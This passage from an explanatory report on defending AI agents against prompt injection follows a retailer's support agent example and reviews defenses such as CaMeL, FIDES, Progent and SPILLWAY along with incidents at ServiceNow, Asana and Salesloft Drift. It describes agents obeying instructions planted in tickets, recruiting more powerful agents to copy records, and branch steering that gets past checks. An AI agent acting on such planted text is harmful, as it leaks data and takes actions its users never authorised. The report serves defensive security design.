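Willison accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but he prefers to keep dangerous tools and data away from the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the retailer, an automated check could screen proposals before a worker reads them, but it shouldn't be the only control on refunds.

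### What an approval screen must show

A worker can't judge a refund if the approval prompt shows only that the agent wants to use the payment tool. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, partly to prevent leaks. Installing a server on the user's own computer is especially risky, so MCP guidance requires the program to display the exact command in full.

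The approval screen should also take its facts from the retailer's own systems. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies "agent-mediated deception", in which an attacker uses a compromised agent against the person it works for. If such an agent wrote the description on the screen, it could present the espresso machine's refund as a correction to the kettle's.

For a refund, ordinary software could look up and display:

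- the product, order number, amount and account that will receive the money
- any earlier refund on the order and whether the warehouse has received a return
- whether a worker or the customer's message first mentioned the order
- whether the retailer can reverse the payment

For a change to a customer record, the screen should show the old and new values side by side. For an email, it should show the full text, the recipient's complete address and the real destination of every link. The screen should display the ticket separately and label it as the customer's words. If the ticket claims that a manager has approved something, the worker needs to see the approval in the retailer's own records.

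With such a screen, the worker would see one proposal for a kettle and another for an espresso machine, which does not appear in the visible complaint. These proposals would be much easier to question than two requests with different order numbers.

### Reads that change something

Reading can leak or change data, although separating it from writing assumes that it has no effects. A request for a web page can leak data, as the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce showed. Opening an email may mark it as read, and a worker may then overlook it. A link in a message may confirm an order or cancel a subscription as soon as a program opens it. In some databases, a query can call a stored function that runs with its owner's permissions and changes data that the agent's own role couldn't change.

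The retailer therefore has to classify each tool by what it does when it runs, not by its name. It could test this by running every reading tool on a copy of its systems and comparing the data before and after. Reading a ticket shouldn't change its status, and the support agent shouldn't be able to open links from a customer's message. If a database query needs a stored function, an administrator should check whose permissions the function uses.

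### The support agent's new permissions

The original agent had all five tools without limits on which tickets, customers or orders it could affect. This table shows one way to rework them:

| Tool | New permission | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Reads only the ticket it is handling, without changing its status or opening links | The agent can't compare tickets to notice that many customers have the same faulty kettle |
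| Search customers | Reads only the record and orders that software has matched to the sender, without free-text notes | A worker has to find the record when a customer writes from a new address |
| Update customer record | Adds a labeled note to that record, which later agent sessions don't read, and proposes any other change | Address changes wait for a worker, and the agent can't use its own notes on earlier tickets |
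| Send email | Drafts a reply to the address on the customer's record, for a worker to send | Customers don't get a personal answer at night |
| Issue refund | Proposes a refund on one of the sender's orders, and a worker approves it | Refunds take longer, and workers have to read each proposal |

The agent still processes untrusted text and private data, so it has properties A and B of the Rule of Two. It no longer has C in any serious form, because it can only add notes, drafts and proposals. Workers hold the permission to send email and issue refunds. If the retailer approves the notes automatically, it has to keep them out of anything customers can see, or the agent could leak data as the one in the Supabase test did.

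A hostile ticket can now do much less. The agent can't export the customer database, because its credential opens only one record. It can't email private data to a new address or change the address on an account by itself. It can still propose a refund for the espresso machine, because that order belongs to the same customer, and it can give the worker a misleading summary. If the worker approved the refund without checking, it would succeed.

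During the day, the retailer keeps most of the agent's usefulness. The agent still reads the ticket, finds the order, prepares the refund and writes the apology, and the worker adds one approval. The retailer loses more at night. A customer who reports a cracked kettle at 2 a.m. would get a fixed acknowledgement and wait until morning for an answer the original agent could have sent within minutes.

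The retailer could recover some of that speed with a rule in its payment software. For example, the software might approve a proposed refund of up to $60 if the warehouse has scanned the returned item, nobody has refunded it before and the night's total is below a limit. The espresso machine refund would fail this check because the customer still has the machine. The kettle refund would also fail until the customer sent the kettle back, and having to return a broken kettle would annoy some customers. But the decision would depend on a warehouse scan, which the text of a ticket can't change.

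## System designs that limit what untrusted text can influence

Under the support agent's new permissions, a worker must approve every refund and email, because any ticket might have steered the agent. Some newer designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, or record which values came from that text. Actions that the text couldn't have influenced can then go ahead without approval.

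### Planning without reading the ticket

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes values between them.

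When the worker asks for a summary of the kettle ticket, the controller fetches the ticket, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the worker. The planted paragraph about the espresso machine may distort the summary, but it never enters the context of the model that can issue refunds.

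Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then verify that the output is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Planted text could also persuade the user to copy private data to an outside website.

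Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another weakness. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model refers to the address only by a variable name, so it can't detect the change.

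### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, to fix this weakness. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It gives every value a label that records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. (CaMeL's labels are also known as capabilities, but they describe data, while Hardy's capabilities granted access.)

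Suppose the worker asks the retailer's agent to refund the broken item on ticket 4127 and send an apology. The plan might look like this:

```
ticket   = read_ticket(4127)
order    = ask_quarantined("Which order arrived broken?",
                           ticket.message, OrderNumber)
customer = search_customers(ticket.sender)
issue_refund(order)
send_email(customer.email, "Sorry about your order. We have refunded it.")
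```

The interpreter reads the ticket and labels its message as text from an outsider. The quarantined model then reads the message and has to return an order number. The planted paragraph might lead it to return the espresso machine's number instead of the kettle's. Either way, the interpreter labels the number as coming from the ticket.

The refund policy might allow automatic refunds only if the order number came from the worker. This number came from the ticket, so the interpreter pauses and asks the worker for approval. CaMeL would pause for the kettle's number too, because it is checking the number's source and hasn't detected an attack. But if the worker had selected the kettle's order on the screen before asking for the refund, the number would have come from the worker, and the refund would have gone through immediately, whatever the ticket contained.

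The apology email needs less scrutiny because the privileged model wrote its text before anyone opened the ticket, and its recipient address comes from the customer's record. The agent found that record using the sender's address, which a mail server can often authenticate. A policy could therefore allow the email without approval.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) praises the design for relying on established security engineering instead of more AI. It also notes a privacy benefit. Extracting an order number is easier than planning, so a company could run a small quarantined model on its own computers, and the provider of the larger planning model would never see the tickets.

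### The labelling rule

CaMeL's policies are useful only if labels stay correct as the agent combines data. Systems of this kind use information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks actions that the labels don't allow. The central rule is that a result is as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

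integrity(z) = min(integrity(x), integrity(y))

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The first line applies Biba's principle to single values, with 2 for trusted and 1 for untrusted. The order number came from a trusted question and an untrusted message, so its integrity is min(2, 1) = 1. The second line keeps only the people who may read both inputs. If staff and Ana may read Ana's record, and staff and Ben may read Ben's, only staff may read a summary of both records. A policy that checks readers would stop the agent from emailing that summary to either customer.

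The rule is deliberately cautious. It treats all of a model's input as used, because software usually can't determine which parts the model used. If the agent summarizes 100 trusted records and one untrusted ticket together, the whole summary becomes untrusted.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this rule to an agent that plans one step at a time. FIDES labels the conversation as trusted or untrusted. If the planning model read a ticket, the conversation would become untrusted, and the agent could no longer take consequential actions. To prevent this, FIDES takes any field that would make the conversation untrusted, stores it in a variable, and shows the model only the variable's name. The model still sees the trusted fields in the same tool result.

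FIDES enforces two main policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted conversation, and a company can also require the action's arguments to be trusted. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

CaMeL's planner has to write its program without seeing any tool results. The planner in FIDES can read a variable's contents, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the variable. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among four types of complaint carries two. A policy may let the planner read such an answer and still act, because the answer is too small to contain an instruction or an account number.

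Even a yes-or-no answer can still cause harm if the agent asks the wrong question. If the retailer's agent asks whether the ticket shows that a manager approved a refund, an attacker needs only a false "yes" to get one. The agent should ask only what the customer is entitled to answer, such as whether the item is broken.

### Progent's written rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools without changing how the agent plans. The checkpoint compares each call's tool name and arguments with written rules. For the kettle ticket, one rule might allow a refund only for the kettle's order and up to $60. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

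Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a model drafts them from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Software then compares the two versions. An update from policy *P* to policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows. An update that only removes permissions passes this test, while one that adds any permission requires approval. The comparison uses a solver that works through the logic of the rules, so planted text can't influence it.

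Suppose the worker asks the agent to deal with the ticket. The first policy might allow the agent only to read it. The model then proposes to allow a refund for the kettle, and the planted paragraph may lead it to propose one for the espresso machine too. Both updates add a permission, so Progent can't apply either without approval, but whoever reviews them still has to notice that the espresso machine refund is wrong.

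Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used in the earlier tests of filters. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every added permission in this test to represent a careless user, so the low rate depended largely on the drafting model resisting the attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes this dependence and adds that people make mistakes when they write the rules themselves. Progent is safer if a person reviews the added permissions, and only 6% of updates on AgentDojo required approval.

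### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They recommend agents that can do less. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to approach this goal:

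| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't react to anything it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't add a tool call to a plan made in advance | The agent can't take on a task it discovers while reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The agent loses detail and can't compare the full documents |
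| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | The software is more complex, and the planner works without seeing the content |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text can't change a program written in advance | The planner has to anticipate every case |
| Context-minimization | The user's words can't influence the final reply, because the software removes them first | The reply may miss details of the request |

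CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. The last pattern is for cases where the user may be the attacker. In the researchers' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to get it to offer a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the query results alone.

For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimization patterns. The retailer could replace the fixed acknowledgement that customers get at night with an action-selector, which could choose between a tracking link, a returns form and a promise that a worker will reply. The worst a hostile ticket could then do is get its sender the wrong message. The daytime agent is closer to the researchers' example of an email assistant, for which they suggest plan-then-execute,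 dual LLM or code-then-execute.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent and FIDES on AgentDojo, each with and without policies. Both used GPT-4o. The completion rates here are averages over AgentDojo's four settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
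| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The counts of successful attacks exclude cases that the researchers believed the benchmark had scored wrongly, including some harmless actions that the policies allowed. The policies stopped every remaining attack on either agent, but they also halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the loss, and using a better model recovered more. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

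Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policies are supposed to prevent. "Deal with this ticket" is the same kind of request. CaMeL has the same difficulty, although *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% for FIDES, since the result depends heavily on the planning model.

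*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents, because a company that cares about security would require approval for every consequential action by an ordinary agent. The researchers therefore counted how many tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24%, FIDES 50%, and the researchers' own agent, Prudentia, 59%. Prudentia builds on FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and policies, so that it avoids opening variables unnecessarily.

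When people could approve actions, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 19. The researchers assumed that reviewers would stop every attack, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives reason to doubt that. Fewer prompts might make reviewers more careful, but the researchers didn't test this.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This could be dangerous at a support desk, because a worker who skims the kettle ticket and endorses it would also endorse the planted paragraph, and the agent could then act on it.

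### The right tool with the wrong argument

A fixed plan stops planted text from adding a tool call, but the text may still change the arguments of a call already in the plan. For example, the agent might refund the espresso machine instead of the kettle. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this parameter poisoning.

The researchers adapted AgentDojo to test this attack, with 144 cases that each have a clean version and an attacked one. These are their results for agents that used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B:

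| Defense | Attacks that worked | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| IPIGuard | 47.9% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |

IPIGuard plans in advance which tools the agent will use and how they depend on each other, and it rejects calls outside that plan. Nearly half the attacks still worked. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 67.4% of the time against IPIGuard, compared with 57.6% against an unprotected agent. CaMeL stopped almost all the attacks because its policies check where each argument came from, but it completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Many legitimate tasks also take an argument from outside text, and labels showing an argument's source aren't enough to distinguish those tasks from attacks.

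AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own defense, is designed to make this distinction for each task. It uses the user's request to identify which fields may determine which arguments. It then traces a proposed argument back to its source text and allows the call only if that text supports the value and comes from a permitted field. In the kettle example, the customer's message could establish that something is broken, but only the retailer's records could establish that a refund is due.

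AuthorityFlow completed almost twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but 9.0% of attacks against it succeeded. It uses a language model for the tracing, and the attack success rate rose to 24.3% when that model was Llama 3.3 70B. The tests didn't include attacks designed to fool the tracing model. The retailer might accept that risk for small refunds in return for more completed tasks, but CaMeL's stricter policies would be better for changes to bank details.

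### Checking only where an action goes

SPILLWAY (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) is designed to complete more tasks by protecting less. It checks the destination of an action, such as an email address or a bank account. Business tools usually return destinations in their own fields, while planted instructions normally arrive in free text such as the body of a message.

The system's central check is a lookup that uses no model. A destination passes if the user named it. If it appeared only in tool results, it has to come from an identity field, such as the sender of an email, and must not also appear in free text. The system also removes passages that look like instructions before the agent reads them. Fixed rules or a small local model can reinstate some legitimate calls that the lookup refused, such as an email to an address that the user asked the agent to find in a document. The local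 model can never approve a destination that appeared in a removed passage.

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo with three fairly small models. Attackers redirected an action in 30.5% of cases with no defense, 3.1% with Progent and none with SPILLWAY. When there was no attack, the agents completed 54.0% of tasks with no defense, 43.7% with Progent and 52.2% with SPILLWAY. The researchers didn't test CaMeL. SPILLWAY added less than one model call per task, while Progent added six to nine in the two settings where the researchers reported its exact figures.

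One of SPILLWAY's removal rules matches the markers that AgentDojo puts around its standard attacks, which real attackers have no reason to use. This probably improved the task scores, because an agent that never reads an attack is less likely to abandon its task. The rule doesn't explain the security result, because the lookup alone also let no attacks through on the one model it was tested on. When the researchers replayed attacks from PISmith, a trained attacker, 0.6% worked, but nobody had yet trained an attacker against SPILLWAY itself.

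SPILLWAY's narrow scope leaves two gaps for a support desk. First, a ticket's sender appears in an identity field, so the lookup treats the sender as a legitimate recipient even if the sender is the attacker. The retailer would also need reader labels to keep other customers' data out of the reply. Second, the lookup doesn't check whether the agent chose the right one among several legitimate targets. A similar lookup for order numbers would reject the espresso machine's number because the customer wrote it in the ticket. But the customer could instead write that "the other order" is also due a refund. The agent would then take the number from the retailer's own records, and the lookup would accept it.

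### Agents that operate a screen

All these designs depend on tools with clear names and arguments. Some agents instead look at a screen and click, and each click normally depends on what they have just seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The planner writes a program before it sees the screen, with branches for what it might find, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which case applies.

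The average plan made 41 tool calls and had 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance with five attempts at each task and about 28% with one. It used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a version based on FIDES used about 30 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

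An attacker can't add an action to such a plan but can influence which branch runs, which the researchers call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but their attacks got past both checks.

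Policies are little help when an agent controls a screen, because a click has no fixed meaning. A click at the same point might close a notice or delete a customer record. A policy can't limit a click to $60 the way it can limit a refund tool. Companies therefore have good reason to connect their agents through named tools wherever the business system offers them, and to use screen control only for systems that have no other connection.

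### False summaries and missing policies

Planted text can also do harm without changing any action or destination. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarizes three emails and sends the summary to a coworker. FIDES can ensure that only the user's request determines the recipient and the decision to send, but one of the emails could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside email.

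The retailer has the same problem when the agent describes a ticket to a worker, so the approval screen still has to take its facts from the retailer's own records. Shi and colleagues likewise say that Progent can't stop attacks that affect only the agent's text. It also can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a product review that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another.

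Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, and Willison says he still finds such policies hard to think through after two decades of work in application security.

Some rules can't be enforced by checking a single tool call. The retailer may want every refund to have a note on the customer's record, but CaMeL's refund policy can't check whether a later step will add one. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with CaMeLoT, an extension that examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and checks each rule against those paths. If a path ends without the note, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

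Finally, the guarantees hold only if the starting labels are right. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so they don't cover a parcel-tracking connector whose developer has planted instructions in its description. The retailer also has to decide who could have written each field its tools return. If it labels customers' delivery notes as trusted, FIDES will show them to the planner, and an instruction in those notes could cause a refund that passes every check.

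## Running agents inside a customer's tenant

The retailer can set labels, policies and credentials only in software it controls. Suppose it replaces its own support agent with a vendor's agent that works in the tenant where the retailer keeps its tickets and customer records. Other companies then run the agent's program, store its credentials and keep many of its logs.

### Who controls which part

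Four parties now share the risk. The model developer trains the model and usually runs it. The agent vendor writes the program around the model, including its standing instructions and tools. The platform stores the business records and enforces permissions on them. The retailer's administrator decides who may use the agent and what it may access.

Each party has only part of the information. The developer's servers process the text of the kettle ticket, but the developer doesn't know the retailer's refund rules. The vendor can record each tool call but doesn't know whether the espresso machine is broken. The platform receives a request with a valid credential but not the text that led to it. The administrator knows the refund rules but may be unable to inspect the vendor's program or the model's context.

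OpenAI divides responsibility according to who runs the agent. If the business runs it, the business is responsible for the agent's program, credentials and access controls, and the model provider only runs the model. If a provider runs the agent, that provider secures the service and keeps tenants separate, but the business still decides who can start the agent, which data it can reach and which actions need approval. The retailer remains responsible for a connector on its own server even when a vendor's agent calls it from the cloud.

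OpenAI also considers whoever deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. That position suits a company that sells agents. It is reasonable for refund limits, which only the retailer can set, but less so for faults that the retailer can neither see nor fix. This table shows who can act on each kind of failure:

| Failure | Who can prevent it | Who can detect it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
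| The agent follows text planted in a ticket | The developer and vendor can make it rarer, and the administrator can limit the agent's permissions | The retailer's staff, who know what the task was | The retailer, if the platform keeps earlier values |
| The agent passes the task to a more powerful agent | The platform, through its defaults, and the administrator, by separating agents | The administrator, by comparing the tools used with the original task | The retailer can correct records, but nobody can recall leaked data |
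| One company's data appears in another's answers | Whoever runs the faulty service | That operator, or a customer who notices unfamiliar data | Nobody, once someone has read it |
| A thief uses tokens that the vendor stored | The vendor, by protecting them, and the administrator, by keeping their permissions narrow | The platform or the administrator, from unusual queries | The vendor and platform can cancel the tokens, and the retailer must replace any passwords in the stolen data |
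| The agent deletes a record by mistake | The administrator, through permissions, and the platform, by delaying deletion | The retailer's staff | The platform, if it kept a copy |

### The ServiceNow ticket

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform on which companies run IT help desks and other internal services. It also supplies a set of agents called Now Assist and one of the models they can use. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then a head of research at the security firm AppOmni, found that text in a ticket could lead one Now Assist agent to call on more powerful ones.

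ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and share work if three conditions hold, and all three held by default. The model has to support this "agent discovery", which both available models did. The agents have to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents on one team when a company deployed them to the same chat channel. Each agent also has to be discoverable, as every published agent was by default. When an agent can't finish a task, a background program called the Orchestrator searches the team for another that can.

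AppOmni describes a test with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and categorizes tickets. The other can read, create and update records in many tables. Costello deployed them to a channel that only an administrator could use, and the attack then went as follows:

1. A user who could create tickets but not read other people's put instructions in the description of a new ticket.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to handle that ticket.
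3. The planted instructions called for reading and changing records, so the first agent recruited the second.
4. The agents copied the contents of another ticket, which the attacker had no right to open, into the attacker's own ticket.

The attacker could then read the stolen text by opening their own ticket, much as in the Supabase case. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello's planted text led an agent to make the attacker an administrator and, where the system could send email, to email records outside the company.

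By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the task. The platform would have stopped the attacker from opening the second ticket directly, but it let the agents open it because an administrator had started their task.

### ServiceNow's view and AppOmni's

ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly, but AppOmni's account, written after that reply, still lists discovery and automatic teams as defaults.

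There is a reasonable case for ServiceNow's position. Discovery is meant to let agents complete tasks that none could complete alone. No access check failed, since the administrator could have opened both tickets. Companies could prevent the attack with existing settings. AppOmni agrees that the attack works only when tools run without supervision, and that an override forcing supervised tools to run on their own is off by default.

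Costello objects to the defaults. He told The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI". An administrator who publishes a harmless ticket-sorting agent may not realize that, by default, it joins a team with an agent that can rewrite records, and so can't weigh the risk. AppOmni reports that most users and even administrators don't know that the programs behind discovery exist.

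Costello has the better argument about the defaults, although his evidence is limited. He doesn't report how often the attack worked or how many customers had a vulnerable configuration. On November 19, 2025, AppOmni also launched a product to defend against this kind of attack (AppOmni, 2025). But a ticket-sorting agent rarely needs to reach one that can change records, whatever the attack's success rate. ServiceNow could have left discovery off until an administrator chose which agents should work together. Customers would have had more to set up, and some would have found the agents less useful at first.

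AppOmni recommends running any tool that can change records or send email in supervised mode and grouping agents into small, single-purpose teams. If malicious instructions in a ticket hijack an agent on such a team, the agent can use only that team's tools. Supervision depends more on the reviewer, who has to notice that sorting a ticket doesn't require copying one ticket into another.

The label "intended" also affects how customers learn of a problem. In October 2025, AppOmni reported a separate flaw to ServiceNow that let an attacker impersonate a user without valid credentials. ServiceNow sent customers wider guidance in January 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation*. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's public record, lists the affected versions of two ServiceNow products, so an administrator can compare them with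 the versions installed. An intended behavior has no affected versions to check, so the administrator has to read the documentation, understand the risk and inspect each agent's settings.

Other platforms also leave this choice to customers. Willison (2025) describes an attack by the security firm Cato on Atlassian's MCP server, in which an employee's agent read an outsider's support ticket and carried out the instructions in it with that employee's permissions. In a customer notice, Atlassian calls connecting such agents "a customer-elected action" and offers precautions. Treating the connection as the customer's choice is fairer when the customer has to turn it on than when the platform has already done so.

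### Lowering the agent's rights to the author's

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a rule that would have stopped the ServiceNow attack. David C takes it from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. If the agent works for a user and reads text by several authors, its rights become

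R(agent) = R(user) ∩ R(author₁) ∩ … ∩ R(authorₙ)

where each R is a set of permitted actions and ∩ keeps only those that every set contains. In Costello's test, the administrator could read both tickets but the attacker could read only one. After opening the attacker's ticket, the agents would have lost access to the other, so they would have had nothing to copy.

The rule resembles Biba's low-water mark, but it uses each author's actual permissions instead of a few integrity levels. This makes it precise inside a company, where the platform knows what each employee may do. The rule is more restrictive for the retailer because customers have no right to issue refunds. The agent would lose that right whenever it opened a customer's ticket, so a worker would have to approve every refund. The platform also has to know who wrote each piece of text, and it may not know this if someone pastes an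 outsider's email into an internal note.

### Asana's MCP server

An agent can expose a company's data without any planted instructions. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that customers could reach their Asana data from other companies' AI applications. On June 4, Asana found a bug that could show users data from other organizations. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. The data could include task details, project information, comments and uploaded files.

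According to UpGuard, the bug seems to have been there since the release, which would mean about five weeks of possible exposure. Asana took the server down and corrected the code, but didn't notify customers until 12 days after it found the bug, on June 16. Lyons reports that the server stayed offline through June 17.

The retailer could not have prevented this with careful permissions. An administrator controls only what the agent may see within the retailer's own tenant, and the platform has to keep tenants apart. Asana's server failed to do that, and the users who received another company's data needn't have done anything wrong.

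The affected customers also could not fully investigate the problem themselves. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) advised administrators to check their logs for use of the server, review AI-generated summaries and answers, and report anything that seemed to come from another organization. These checks could show a company what it had received by mistake, but not whether its own data had reached others. It depended on Asana for that information, and Asana offered affected companies a list of the users whose data others might have read.

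An AI-generated summary also makes such a leak harder to find. An employee would probably notice another company's project on a page of search results, but may miss one unfamiliar sentence in a summary that combines ten projects. The employee may then copy that sentence into a report, where it will remain even after the server is fixed.

Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, so a company that had kept its staff off it would apparently have avoided the problem. Administrators can now allow or block particular MCP applications, but only on Asana's Enterprise+ and older Enterprise plans. A smaller customer may therefore have to rely on telling staff not to connect these applications.

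### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers could connect it to Salesforce, where they kept records of accounts, sales and support cases. Drift needed OAuth tokens to use these records. In August 2025 a thief obtained these tokens and used them to take data directly from customers' Salesforce tenants.

The thefts ran from at least August 8 to August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, according to *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025). That makes the breach far larger than any demonstrated injection attack on a business agent, and the thief didn't have to deceive a model.

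The thief queried Salesforce for users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large amounts of data, and searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services. Customers and staff often put these in support cases. A token for one chat agent could therefore give the thief access to a company's cloud storage, which the agent had no permission to open.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. The tokens included refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have shut out a thief who had a working refresh token. Canceling the tokens ended the thief's access to Salesforce through Drift, but any cloud password in the stolen cases would still work until the customer changed it.

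Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. By August 28, Google's investigators had found that the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised all customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A customer that acted only on the first notice would have left some connections open.

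Larsen and colleagues attribute the breach to the stolen tokens, not to a flaw in Salesforce's platform. The thief presented Salesforce with genuine credentials. The retailer could have reduced the damage by denying a sales chat agent access to support cases, if its work didn't require them, and by keeping passwords out of tickets. But it couldn't have protected the tokens, because Salesloft held them.

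### Identities for agents

If an agent signs in as the worker who started it, the platform's log may show only that worker's name. Staff then can't tell the worker's changes from the agent's, and revoking the account's access to stop the agent would also lock out the worker. Products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID address this by giving each agent its own identity in the directory where the company manages employee accounts.

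OpenAI recommends recording the agent's name, its software, which copy is running, the task, the session and the person it is working for. At the start of a task, the agent would receive a token tied to that task and person. It would exchange this token for a short-lived credential each time it needed a resource. If the kettle ticket went wrong, the retailer could cancel the agent's authority for that task without interrupting its other work.

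Giving an agent its own identity doesn't limit what it can do. The ServiceNow agents would have done the same damage under their own identities if those identities had administrator rights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and four other agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand, therefore recommends a registry that ties each agent to an approved role. Services would refuse any agent missing from the registry, and staff would regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

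The six agencies also want services to check permissions on every request. In one of their invented examples, an agent that sorts support tickets gets broad access at startup and keeps using it without another check. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling component can use account tools that should have required a new check, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

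Companies can't yet rely on a common standard for how agents prove their identity and authority. One proposal, which OpenAI cites, was still an individual draft in August 2026, not an Internet Engineering Task Force standard. If a retailer uses agents from several vendors, each vendor may identify its agents and tasks differently.

### Switches for connectors and actions

Administrators can turn off individual apps and actions in company-managed ChatGPT workspaces, choose which groups get a connector in Claude, and deny an application access to the whole tenant on Microsoft's platform. ServiceNow's supervised mode applies to individual tools.

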